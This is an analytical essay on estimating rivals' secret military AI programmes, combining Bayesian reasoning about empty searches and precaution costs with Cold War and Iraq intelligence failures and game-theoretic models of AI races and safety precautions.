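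These are good reasons to search harder, widen the range of an estimate and pay for precautions. The bias in the visible evidence is also a reason to raise the estimate itself, as far as the rival's record of concealment supports. But the severity of an outcome doesn't make it more likely. Analysts also don't always err on the low side. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* suggests that a CIA officer who knew Aldrich Ames, a colleague who spied for Moscow, would see a greater risk of betrayal than one who had never met a traitor. False certainty may work once on an official who ignores a 5 per cent chance, but afterwards that official can't tell a serious warning from a routine one.

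### What a search that finds nothing is worth

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. To apply it to a search, the analyst needs three numbers, and those used here are all invented.

- **The prior**, which is the probability of a hidden programme before the search: 20 per cent.
- **The detection probability**, which is the chance that the search finds a programme of a given size if one exists: 80 per cent.
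- **The false alarm rate**, which is the chance that the search reports a programme when none exists: 5 per cent.

Imagine 1,000 rivals in this position. Two hundred have a hidden programme, and the search finds 160 of them and misses 40. The other 800 have none, but the search raises a false alarm about 40 of them and finds nothing on the remaining 760.

The search therefore finds nothing in 800 cases, but a programme exists in 40 of them, so finding nothing lowers the estimated probability of a programme from 20 per cent to 5. The search raises an alarm in the other 200 cases, and a programme exists in 160 of them, so an alarm raises the estimate to 80 per cent.

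With p for the prior, D for the detection probability and F for the false alarm rate, the general formula for a search that finds nothing is:

new estimate = p(1 − D) / [p(1 − D) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

If the detection probability is only 30 per cent, the search misses 140 of the 200 programmes. The new estimate is then 140 out of 900, or about 16 per cent. The analyst learns little from finding nothing, because the search would probably have missed a programme even if there were one.

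If an alarm would raise the estimate, an empty search must lower it. In the first example, the search has an 80 per cent chance of lowering the estimate to 5 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of raising it to 80 per cent, which averages to the prior of 20 per cent. The average must equal the prior because an analyst who expected the estimate to rise whatever happened should have raised it before searching. Some analysts instead raise the estimate after an empty search, treating it as a sign that the rival is good at hiding. If they would also raise it after an alarm, no search result can refute it.

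This was part of what went wrong over Iraq. According to a Washington Post account quoted in The American Conservative's *Incompetently or Dishonestly, Iraq Evidence Was Skewed*, an official commission found that leading analysts had discounted contrary evidence as skilful Iraqi deception, until their hypotheses became "immune to evidence".

An absence can be evidence for a programme. If a Chinese university's drone-swarm researchers all stopped publishing in the same month, secrecy would be a reasonable explanation, since researchers who have just joined a secret project are more likely to stop publishing than those who haven't. The analyst should decide beforehand which absences would count for a programme and which would count against one. Otherwise it is easy to read any gap as a threat. Garthoff describes a long pause in Soviet missile tests in 1958–59. US Air Force intelligence thought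 the tests had paused because the missile worked and was already going into service, but they had paused because the missile had problems.

Finding nothing is weak evidence that no programme exists if the search was unlikely to find one. The programme may be too small to see, for example if its data centre fits in a container. The search may also be of the wrong kind, since satellite pictures of power stations reveal nothing about software for a drone.

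Repeated searches can also give false comfort. Two independent searches, each with a 30 per cent chance of detection, would lower the estimate from 20 to about 12 per cent if both found nothing, and ten would lower it to about 1 per cent. But if the programme is in a tunnel, ten satellite passes will all miss it for the same reason, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

Outsiders seldom know the detection probability. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could find by combining all their methods. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), which models a race between technologies for hiding a nuclear programme and technologies for detecting one, assumes a 50 per cent chance of detection when the two are equally advanced. With that figure, finding nothing would lower the estimate from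 the prior of 20 per cent to about 12 per cent. The 50 per cent is a modelling choice, and nobody has measured the detection probability for AI.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

A hedge is a precaution against a danger that someone thinks possible but not probable. Suppose a hedge costs 10 and fully prevents a loss of 100 (again, invented numbers). Without it, the expected loss is 100 times the probability of the danger, so the hedge is worth buying when that probability is above 10 per cent.

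After the good search, the estimated chance of a programme is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 5, and the government should not buy the hedge. After the poor search, the estimate is about 16 per cent, and the government should buy the hedge even though it still thinks there is an 84 per cent chance that no programme exists. If the possible loss were 1,000, the hedge would break even at a 1 per cent chance of a programme. The government can therefore justify a precaution without inflating a low estimate.

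Inflating the probability that a programme exists does harm when the government chooses between hedges. If the probability is 16 per cent, a hedge against a loss of 100 is worth at most 16. If the analyst reports the programme as a fact, the same hedge seems worth up to 100. An official who would have bought a reasonable hedge based on the 16 per cent estimate may instead buy one that costs five times what it is worth.

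The threshold can also be used to judge whether a search is worth making. With the 20 per cent prior and no search, the government would buy the hedge at a cost of 10. With the good search, it would buy the hedge only after an alarm, and its expected cost, including losses from missed programmes, would fall to 6. The poor search saves nothing, because the government would buy the hedge with or without an alarm. In this example, a search that finds nothing changes the decision only if its detection probability is above about 58 per cent.

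A real hedge may prevent only half the loss, which raises the threshold from 10 to 20 per cent. The rival may also respond, since, as *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* puts it, "reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression". If that response costs the government another 10, the hedge costs 20 in total, and the threshold for a hedge that prevents only half the loss rises to 40 per cent.

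A precaution like better network security, which would also help against criminals and threatens nobody, needs much less evidence to justify it than a new offensive weapon does. So when someone says the country should assume the worst, it matters which precaution they have in mind.

### Where the method runs into trouble

The prior is the easiest number to dispute. Analysts have few known cases of hidden military AI programmes to calculate it from, and two sensible ones could start from very different figures. The table applies the same searches to three invented priors, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent throughout.

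| Prior | Nothing found, 80% detection probability | Nothing found, 30% detection probability | Alarm, 80% detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 4% | 46% |
| 20% | 5% | 16% | 80% |
| 50% | 17% | 42% | 94% |

The analysts still disagree after the search, but they may agree about what to do. If the good search finds nothing, anyone whose prior was below about 35 per cent falls under the 10 per cent threshold and should not buy the hedge. If the search raises an alarm, all three should buy the hedge. When the search is poor, the prior matters much more, and the analysts should argue about it openly. An analyst who starts at 50 per cent because they "don't know" is also making a substantive and, in this case, rather alarming claim.

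Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the probabilities of possible outcomes, or even on a complete list of those outcomes. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that states face deep uncertainty about AI. A government can't be sure what its rival has developed or stolen, or whether its own agencies know as much as they claim, and it can't foresee how these uncertainties will change.

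A range reflects the uncertainty here better than a single figure. If analysts can say only that the chance of a programme is between 2 and 8 per cent, the whole range is below the 10 per cent threshold, so the government can still apply it. If the range is 2 to 30 per cent, it crosses the threshold, and the government has to decide how cautious to be. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay by Sullivan and Feldman recommends choosing a base case and then testing policies against more dangerous ones. Planners can then prepare for the worst case without using it as their estimate.

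Some people would give up on probabilities and use a minimax rule, which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is a cost of 10 with the hedge and a loss of 100 without it, so the rule favours the hedge. It would do so even if the hedge cost 99, which amounts to acting as if the programme certainly existed.

A milder version, minimax regret, minimises the most the government could lose by making the wrong choice. Buying the hedge wastes 10 if there is no programme, while not buying it leaves the government 90 worse off if there is one. This rule favours the hedge as long as it costs less than 50, just as if the chance of a programme were 50 per cent.

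Minimax makes sense for a single overwhelming danger when the hedge is cheap and nobody can usefully estimate the odds. It works badly as a general policy, because a government that applied it to every danger its analysts could think of would soon run out of money. Minimax also fails to settle the choice if the hedge could itself lead to a disaster, for example by frightening a nuclear-armed rival into striking first. Then both choices have a terrible worst case, and the government has to judge which is more likely.

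Deception is a harder problem for Bayes' rule, because the rival may know how the search works and design its programme to evade it. Suppose there is an even chance that it has done so and has cut the detection probability from 80 per cent to 10. The average detection probability is then 45 per cent, and finding nothing lowers the estimate to about 13 per cent instead of 5. That is enough to justify the hedge. If concealment is so good that the search is equally likely to raise an alarm whether or not there is a programme, finding nothing leaves the estimate at the prior of 20 per cent and gives no reason to raise it.

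The rival can also plant false signs, such as an empty building with large cooling units. If this raises the false alarm rate to 40 per cent, an alarm takes the estimate only to 33 per cent. A state may also be secretive because it is hiding a weakness. American intelligence knew that Saddam Hussein had deceived weapons inspectors in the 1990s and, according to the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, assumed that he was hiding weapons, when he was in fact concealing that he had none. If every state with a programme would deceive inspectors, but so would half of those without one, catching a rival in a lie should raise a 20 per cent estimate only to 33 per cent.

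## How past estimates of secret weapons programmes went wrong

Historians can now use declassified records to compare what governments believed a rival was hiding with what the rival had. The estimates were too high in four of the best-known cases and too low in three.

### The bomber gap, 1955–58

In the mid-1950s American analysts saw so little of the Soviet armed forces that parades and air displays were some of their best evidence. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official history, reports that at a 1955 display ten M-4 Bisons, a new heavy bomber, apparently flew past the reviewing stand and then came round again in different formations. Observers concluded that the Soviet air force had at least 20. Because some of any air force's planes are always out of service, analysts then assumed that 20 in the air meant up to 40 in all.

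They also had to forecast how many more bombers the Soviets would build. They had expected Soviet designers to work up in stages to something like the American B-52, so the Bison's early appearance looked like a crash programme. In March 1956 a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the joint judgement of the American agencies, put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, another heavy bomber, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. The estimate acknowledged that it relied partly on the agencies' own view of what Soviet leaders would think they needed, and warned that Moscow might turn to missiles instead.

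Moscow did turn to missiles. It built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in its bomber force. The trick at the air display explains little of the error, because it added perhaps 30 aircraft to the count, while the forecast was about 500 too high.

In July 1956, U-2 spy planes photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. According to the C&E Museum, the photographs allowed the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s to "catch up". The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* notes that the empty bases didn't by themselves prove that production had stopped, and the estimates came down gradually. John Eisenhower compared two of them for his father's White House in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1957 estimate forecast 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers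 for 1959, and the 1958 estimate forecast 100 to 150.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Its leaders then boasted of their missile strength. American analysts could follow the tests but could not find any deployed missiles. Even so, the 1958 estimate that Eisenhower summarised was that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs in 1962, or possibly in 1961.

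Analysts had filled the gap by assuming that the Soviets had been deploying their first ICBM fairly steadily for several years, according to a 1961 paper published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. The agencies disagreed about how fast deployment was going, as a CIA official's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) show. The table compares their 1960 forecasts with the NIE of September 1961, which the State Department reprints in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*.

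| Estimate | ICBM launchers in 1961 | ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| NIE, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Historians usually put the true number of deployed launchers in September 1961 at about four. Even the Army and Navy had forecast more than ten times that number.

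The new evidence came from Corona photographic satellites and, according to Gresham, partly from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. Analysts identified ICBM sites in the field for the first time. The sites closely resembled installations at the Soviet test range, so analysts knew what to look for. Many places they had suspected turned out to have no missiles.

The September estimate also considered how much the search could have missed. It judged that coverage was good for more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. The low end of its range, 10, allowed for the Soviets having only a few launchers. The high end, 25, allowed for a few undetected sites but didn't assume that the uncovered territory was full of missiles.

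Analysts now also understood why the Soviet Union had so few ICBMs. Its first ICBM was powerful and reliable but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. They concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to field a small force and wait for a better missile. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had built 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which were mostly aimed at Europe and couldn't reach the United States.

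### Team B, 1976

In the 1960s the estimates became too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says American forecasters failed to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments. By the mid-1970s the build-up was obvious. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2008) says the American ICBM force then had about 2,200 warheads, and the Soviet Union was adding about 500 a year to its own.

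A presidential advisory board thought the NIEs were still too mild and asked for outsiders to review the same secret evidence, which three teams did. The team that examined Soviet objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, is usually what people mean by Team B. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that its members were chosen because they already took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat. Their task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the NIEs suggested. This was closer to advocacy than estimation, because a good case can be made for a conclusion that is probably false.

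The team's treatment of submarine detection shows where this could lead. American missile submarines were safe as long as nobody could find them in the open ocean, and the NIE gave the Soviets little chance of doing so within ten years. Team B pointed out that the Soviets had spent heavily since the mid-1960s on methods that did not depend on sound, such as sensing a submarine's magnetism or wake. Nobody had seen a working system, but the report called "the absence of a deployed system by this time" difficult to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

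Heavy spending without a visible result may mean that the research succeeded in secret or that it failed. By Bayes' rule, seeing no system is evidence of secret success only if seeing none is more likely when a hidden system exists than when no system exists. Team B gave no reason to think so. Its objection to a confident ten-year forecast about research that Americans barely understood was stronger. That lack of understanding was a reason to give a wider range of estimates, and the report recommended a neutral scientific review before anyone made a firmer forecast.

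The Soviet navy fitted wake sensors to some of its submarines, but no evidence has emerged that it could reliably find American missile submarines in the open ocean. In 1976 the Soviets had just over 20 Backfire bombers in service, and Team B forecast that they would have built perhaps 500 by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who studied the declassified report in the 1990s, put the actual 1984 figure at 235.

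Soviet documents that emerged after the Cold War also undermine Team B's account of Soviet motives. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Soviet Missile Threat* (2008) quotes the researcher Pavel Podvig, who found that the build-up came mainly from the inertia of the arms industry and a lack of means to restrain it. Podvig adds that this did not make Soviet programmes benign. Garthoff concluded that almost all of Team B's criticisms of the NIEs had been wrong.

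In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence endorsed outside review and praised the two teams that had worked on technical questions. But it found that the choice of members for the objectives team had predetermined the result. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan disagreed, arguing that the estimates had been misleading for years, so it made sense to pick their critics, just as a similar exercise in 1962 might have picked people who had doubted the missile gap.

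Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had judged the procedures without deciding who was right. Accuracy is the main test of an estimate, but in 1978 nobody in Washington had the Soviet records needed to check it. Senator Gary Hart thought worst-case analysis was useful but should not dominate an NIE, which should give the intelligence director's own best judgement of what was likely to happen.

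### Iraq's weapons, 2002

When United Nations inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, American intelligence lost much of its information about the country. Analysts could still see that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes and that lorries were moving around sites once linked to chemical weapons. German intelligence also passed on the claims of an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons.

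Most analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein, who had hidden weapons before, was still hiding them. They took the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy for centrifuge parts for enriching uranium, although specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were for rockets. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. It also judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and, if left unchecked, would probably have a bomb within the decade.

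After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with unrestricted access, found old chemical munitions but no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The tubes were for rockets, and Curveball had made up the laboratories he described. Inspectors who returned to Iraq in November 2002, before the war, had also found neither stockpiles nor a revived nuclear programme, but Washington did not revise the NIE.

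The Senate's 2004 inquiry criticised analysts for "layering", or building new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. A conclusion that depended on several doubtful steps could then look as certain as any one of them. In 2005 a presidential commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgements, but said analysts had worked in a climate that discouraged doubt.

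### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The CIA made the opposite mistake at the start of the Cold War. In 1946 its estimating office expected a Soviet atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the office's forecasts became more precise but less accurate as the work went on.

Soviet nuclear sites were closed to outsiders, so analysts estimated Soviet progress from the supply of uranium. Pre-war geological surveys had found no rich uranium ore in the Soviet Union. Britain and the United States had bought up foreign supplies, and Western governments restricted exports of related equipment. Analysts then assumed the Soviets would go no faster than the Americans had.

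There was evidence against the uranium figures. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, East Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for that much calcium of that purity was making uranium metal. Shipping papers also showed three railway cars of it leaving for a Soviet uranium plant. The monthly shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. Analysts saw that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors but decided that Soviet ore reserves could not support them.

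The worst-case estimate assumed that the Soviets had only a small pilot reactor and would now move at the American pace, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date for a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The worst case was too late because it rested on the same uranium figures as the best estimate. The Soviets had found usable deposits in the Urals and were working with ore that often contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium. They also had German scientists and stolen American designs, and they knew a bomb would work.

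American aircraft picked up the test's fallout within days. According to the National Security Archive, the estimators still repeated the mid-1953 date in a paper they produced three days before President Truman announced the test.

### Soviet biological weapons after 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed weapons under cover of work on vaccines and medicines.

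The most visible sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some independent scientists found this explanation believable. American officials suspected a leak and accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Their suspicion was correct, but Western agencies lacked a sound estimate of the programme's size. They were looking mainly at military laboratories, but much of the work was in institutes with a legitimate reason to grow dangerous microbes.

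In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western governments had thought. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later told the Americans that it had employed about 30,000 people. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Researchers who visited Sverdlovsk that year mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

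### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. International inspectors kept checking Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing missing. Western agencies knew that Iraq was trying to buy centrifuge parts abroad, and many analysts thought it was five to ten years from a bomb.

After the bombing, however, Iraq had started a large secret effort to enrich uranium. One of its methods used calutrons, huge electromagnetic machines that the Americans had built during the Second World War and then largely abandoned as inefficient. Few analysts expected anyone to choose them. The US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993) reports that the American target list contained two nuclear sites when the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, and that inspectors later found more than 20 sites involved in the programme. A defector told the inspectors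 about the calutrons, and in June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying the machines away.

### Where the errors came from

Each of these estimates relied on an assumption to fill a gap in the evidence. The table lists each assumption, what exposed it and roughly how long it lasted.

| Case | Assumption | What exposed it | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber gap | Moscow wanted a bomber fleet like Washington's | U-2 photographs | 3 years |
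| Missile gap | Moscow was steadily deploying its first ICBM | Satellites and a spy | 4 years |
| Team B | Expensive research had probably worked | Soviet records | 15 years or more |
| Iraq, 2002 | Iraq still had what it used to hide | Unrestricted searches | 1 to 2 years |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Moscow was short of uranium and would match the American pace | Fallout | 3 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | Military laboratories were the main part of the programme | Defectors | More than 15 years |
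| Iraq before 1991 | Nobody would use an obsolete method | A defector and inspectors | Up to 10 years |

Poor collection left gaps in the evidence each time, but it didn't determine whether analysts would overestimate or underestimate. Reasoning from American experience, they expected the Soviet Union to build more bombers than it did and to get the atomic bomb later than it did. Team B called this habit "mirror-imaging" and criticised the NIEs for it at length. It then attributed the most threatening motives to Soviet leaders instead of American ones, but the documents support that assumption no better.

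Worst-case inference explains fewer of these errors than its critics often suppose. It clearly influenced Team B and probably contributed to the error over Iraq. But the figures in the 1956 bomber forecast were labelled likely, so a rule against worst-case inference would not have excluded them. A worst-case calculation also failed to prevent surprise at the Soviet atomic test in 1949. Analysts can only find the worst case among the possibilities their other assumptions allow.

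Institutional politics explains some of the spread between estimates. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles and consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet forces, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. Politics does not explain why even the lowest 1960 missile forecast was so far off.

States also exaggerated some weapons and hid others. The Soviet Union exaggerated its bomber and missile forces, which could deter an attack only if the United States believed they existed. It hid its biological weapons because they broke a treaty, and Iraq hid its enrichment plants after Israel bombed and destroyed one of its reactors. An analyst should therefore ask whether a rival gains more from being feared or from being overlooked. In 2002 Iraq probably wanted both, to deter Iran and to avoid an American attack, which made its behaviour hard to interpret.

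An error in one direction may also lead to a later error in the other. The 2005 commission thought that analysts were readier to assume the worst about Iraq in 2002 because they had underestimated it before 1991. Estimates of Soviet weapons also alternated, too low in 1949, too high in the 1950s, too low in the 1960s and too high with Team B. Nobody has shown that each mistake caused the next, but when Moynihan defended Team B, he explicitly called for correcting for earlier mistakes.

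Four overestimates and three underestimates do not show which mistake is more common. These cases are famous because they went wrong, and accurate estimates seldom get an inquiry. The September 1961 NIE that ended belief in the missile gap also confirmed the existing estimate of 250 to 300 shorter-range launchers, but few people remember that. Steury notes that the office that missed Stalin's bomb was right about the bigger question of whether Soviet moves in the late 1940s would lead to an attack on the West, which it judged unlikely. The list also omits any secret programme that stayed secret, so it probably contains too few underestimates.

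### What carries over to AI

The uranium case is the closest warning for anyone who uses a chip count to cap an estimate of Chinese AI. Analysts in the 1940s were right that a bomb needed uranium, but they missed some of the supply and underestimated what the Soviets could do with poor ore. Analysts can also miss chips, and better algorithms get more from weak hardware. A shortage of chips is still good evidence, but an analyst should abandon the cap if they find evidence comparable to the 30 tons of calcium, such as cooling equipment or electrical transformers far beyond what the known chips need.

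Soviet scientists in 1949 also benefited from knowing that a bomb was possible, and Chinese AI developers benefit in the same way from American releases. The American timetable is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a rival can follow. The Soviet comparison is less useful for judging whether a rival can get ahead.

The missile gap suggests that analysts should consider what a rival would choose to build as well as what it could build. Soviet leaders could have deployed more of their first ICBM but decided to wait for a better one. A Chinese general might similarly decide not to pay for a secret frontier model when Chinese companies publish good models every few months. That makes a secret model less likely, but it hardly lowers the chance that the PLA is secretly using the published ones.

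Errors in estimates of military AI are harder to correct than the Cold War errors were. Photographs could show bombers on runways, and air samples could contain debris from an atomic test, but photographs of data centres and drones show little about the software inside them. Biopreparat is a better precedent for hidden AI programmes than the missile gap because it hid military work inside a civilian industry that used the same equipment. Defectors exposed its scale more than 15 years after it began.

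AI analysts have one advantage over the analysts who studied the Bison bomber, in that they can download an open-weight model and test it. But they have less time to correct a mistaken estimate, because after three years nobody will be using the models it describes, whereas a bomber forecast still concerned the same bombers.

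## How worst-case estimates feed an arms race

Two governments that only want to be safe can still end up in an arms race. One displays a new weapon. The other can't tell how well it works, assumes it works very well, and builds something to match. The first government must then estimate that response, and if it also assumes the worst, it builds more.

Suppose each side wants as many drones as it thinks the other has, and each estimates 20 per cent too high. Country A has 100 drones, so country B estimates 120 and builds that many. A then estimates that B has 144 and builds up to that number. After six build-ups in total, the larger force has about 300 drones. With accurate estimates, both sides would have stopped at 100.

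The overestimate alone is not enough to start an arms race. If each side were content with 80 per cent of what it thought the other had, the same error would not lead to one. The two sides would also race just as fast with perfectly accurate estimates if each wanted 20 per cent more than the other had.

### From a Beijing parade to an Ohio factory

In September 2025 China paraded several models of drone meant to fly into battle alongside fighter jets without a human pilot. The Pentagon then concluded that its own programme for such drones was behind China's, according to three American defence and intelligence officials cited by Frenkel and colleagues. Officials pressed American companies to speed up. In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence start-up, began making similar drones at a factory outside Columbus, Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described this as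 part of an effort to close the gap.

An alarming conclusion and then a response followed a visible advance, but this sequence does not prove that each caused the next. The officials are unnamed, and Frenkel and colleagues do not report when Anduril set its schedule or how much of the three months was due to Pentagon pressure. Anduril announced the factory in January 2025, eight months before the parade, so the parade can at most have brought production forward.

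The Pentagon may also have been right. Its officials could have had secret evidence about Chinese production, and the parade may only have made the matter more urgent. The reporting does not show whether they had concluded that China was ahead or were assuming the worst.

There is no reported Chinese estimate of the Ohio factory, so the last step of the loop is undocumented. A Chinese analyst could certainly find reasons for alarm. The Pentagon's latest budget requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems, and in January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to "accelerate like hell" in adopting AI. The analyst might read this as preparation for an attack rather than a reply to a parade, but no such reading has been documented.

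### When a precaution provokes a response

In the earlier example, a hedge that cost 10 against a loss of 100 was worth buying if the chance of a hidden programme was above 10 per cent. If the hedge also provokes a response that costs the government another 10, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. The government that put the chance at 16 per cent after a poor search should no longer buy the hedge.

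The rival may not respond. If there is a 16 per cent chance that the programme exists, the hedge is still worth buying as long as the chance of a response is below about 60 per cent. The government therefore needs to estimate both what the rival has and how it will react. An analyst who reports the programme as a fact makes it seem unnecessary to estimate the reaction, because a total cost of 20 looks small beside a certain loss of 100.

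A precaution can also make the feared programme more likely. Suppose a rival's programme would cost a government 100, and a hedge costing 10 would prevent three-quarters of that loss. If the chance of such a programme is 16 per cent, buying the hedge lowers the government's expected cost from 16 to 14. But if the purchase frightens the rival into considering a programme of its own, and the chance rises to 30 per cent, the expected cost becomes 17.5, which is more than the 16 the government would have faced without the hedge.

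People who favour assuming the worst often expect a strong defence to persuade a rival to give up, and sometimes they will be right. If deterring the rival saves the government 5, the threshold for the original hedge falls from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. Weakness can also tempt a rival that would otherwise have held back.

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of when precautions cause alarm in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), which traces the dilemma to the lack of any higher authority to protect states. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. Even a peaceful state then has to buy weapons that threaten its neighbours, who cannot tell it from an aggressor. When defending is easier and the weapons look different, states can protect themselves without alarming anyone. *The Security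 Dilemma Revisited* (1997) uses Jervis's term "spiral model" for how states that seek only security can still drive each other to compete.

On this account, knowing more about a rival usually helps if it reveals what the rival wants. A state that buys only defensive weapons shows that it is probably not planning an attack. Knowing exactly how strong the rival is helps less, because a peaceful government can change its mind or lose power. AI makes intentions hard to read because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Experts disagree about which side AI will help more.

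### Whether better information calms a race

Some researchers have modelled races to be the first to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an AI much stronger than today's. The main danger in these models is that a developer in a hurry skips precautions and its system accidentally causes a disaster that harms everyone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

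A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the loser as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own precautions. The table uses their formulas to give the chance of a disaster with two teams.

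| Enmity (e) | Maximum skill (µ) | Neither team knows any skill level | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest, but it requires teams not to know even their own skill. The last two columns are more useful to an intelligence agency because they show the effect of learning a rival's skill. In the second row, this knowledge raises the chance of a disaster from 33 to 42 per cent. In the third row, where enmity is lower and skill varies less, it lowers the chance from 56 to 42 per cent.

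A team that knows only its own skill takes big risks when that skill is low, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both teams know both skill levels, the leader takes risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong. If skill varies widely, two teams are more likely to be close in skill than to both be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead, which is its score minus the rival's, and on a number m that they call decisiveness:

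chance of winning = 1 / [1 + exp(−m × lead)]

A state with a lead of 0.1 has a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 2, a 65 per cent chance when m is 6, and an over 99 per cent chance when m is 50.

They find that knowing the rival's position makes the race safer when luck matters a lot and more dangerous when small leads are decisive. In the high-enmity example they plot, the change comes when m is about 6. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners against a close rival, and states that discover they are far apart compete less. If a small lead settles the race, a state that discovers a close rival has a strong reason to drop precautions. Better information may therefore make a race safer early on, when nobody knows which methods will work, and more dangerous near the finish.

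Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of how knowledge of a rival's progress affects an arms race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Washington that it had a close rival, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race, since its rivals did not know how far it had got. But in the missile race, the Americans' ignorance of Soviet progress made the race worse, because they thought they were behind.

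The missile race does not fit their model well. In the model, a state knows its own skill and the range in which its rival's skill might fall, but American estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1950s were too high. Neither this model nor Armstrong and colleagues' model includes an analyst who always overestimates the rival.

The 2013 formulas still suggest that such an analyst could make a disaster more likely. When both skill levels are known and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead in skill, up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a lead of 1 takes full precautions. If its analysts report a lead of only 0.2, it cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the chance of a disaster rises from zero to 80 per cent. By this reasoning, an American government that imagined a hidden Chinese model just behind its own could take fewer precautions than it would if it knew the real gap, and so raise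 the risk of a disaster.

Overestimating the rival might persuade a state that is behind to stop competing, but only if the two are not too hostile to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models similar races, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up. When hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous.

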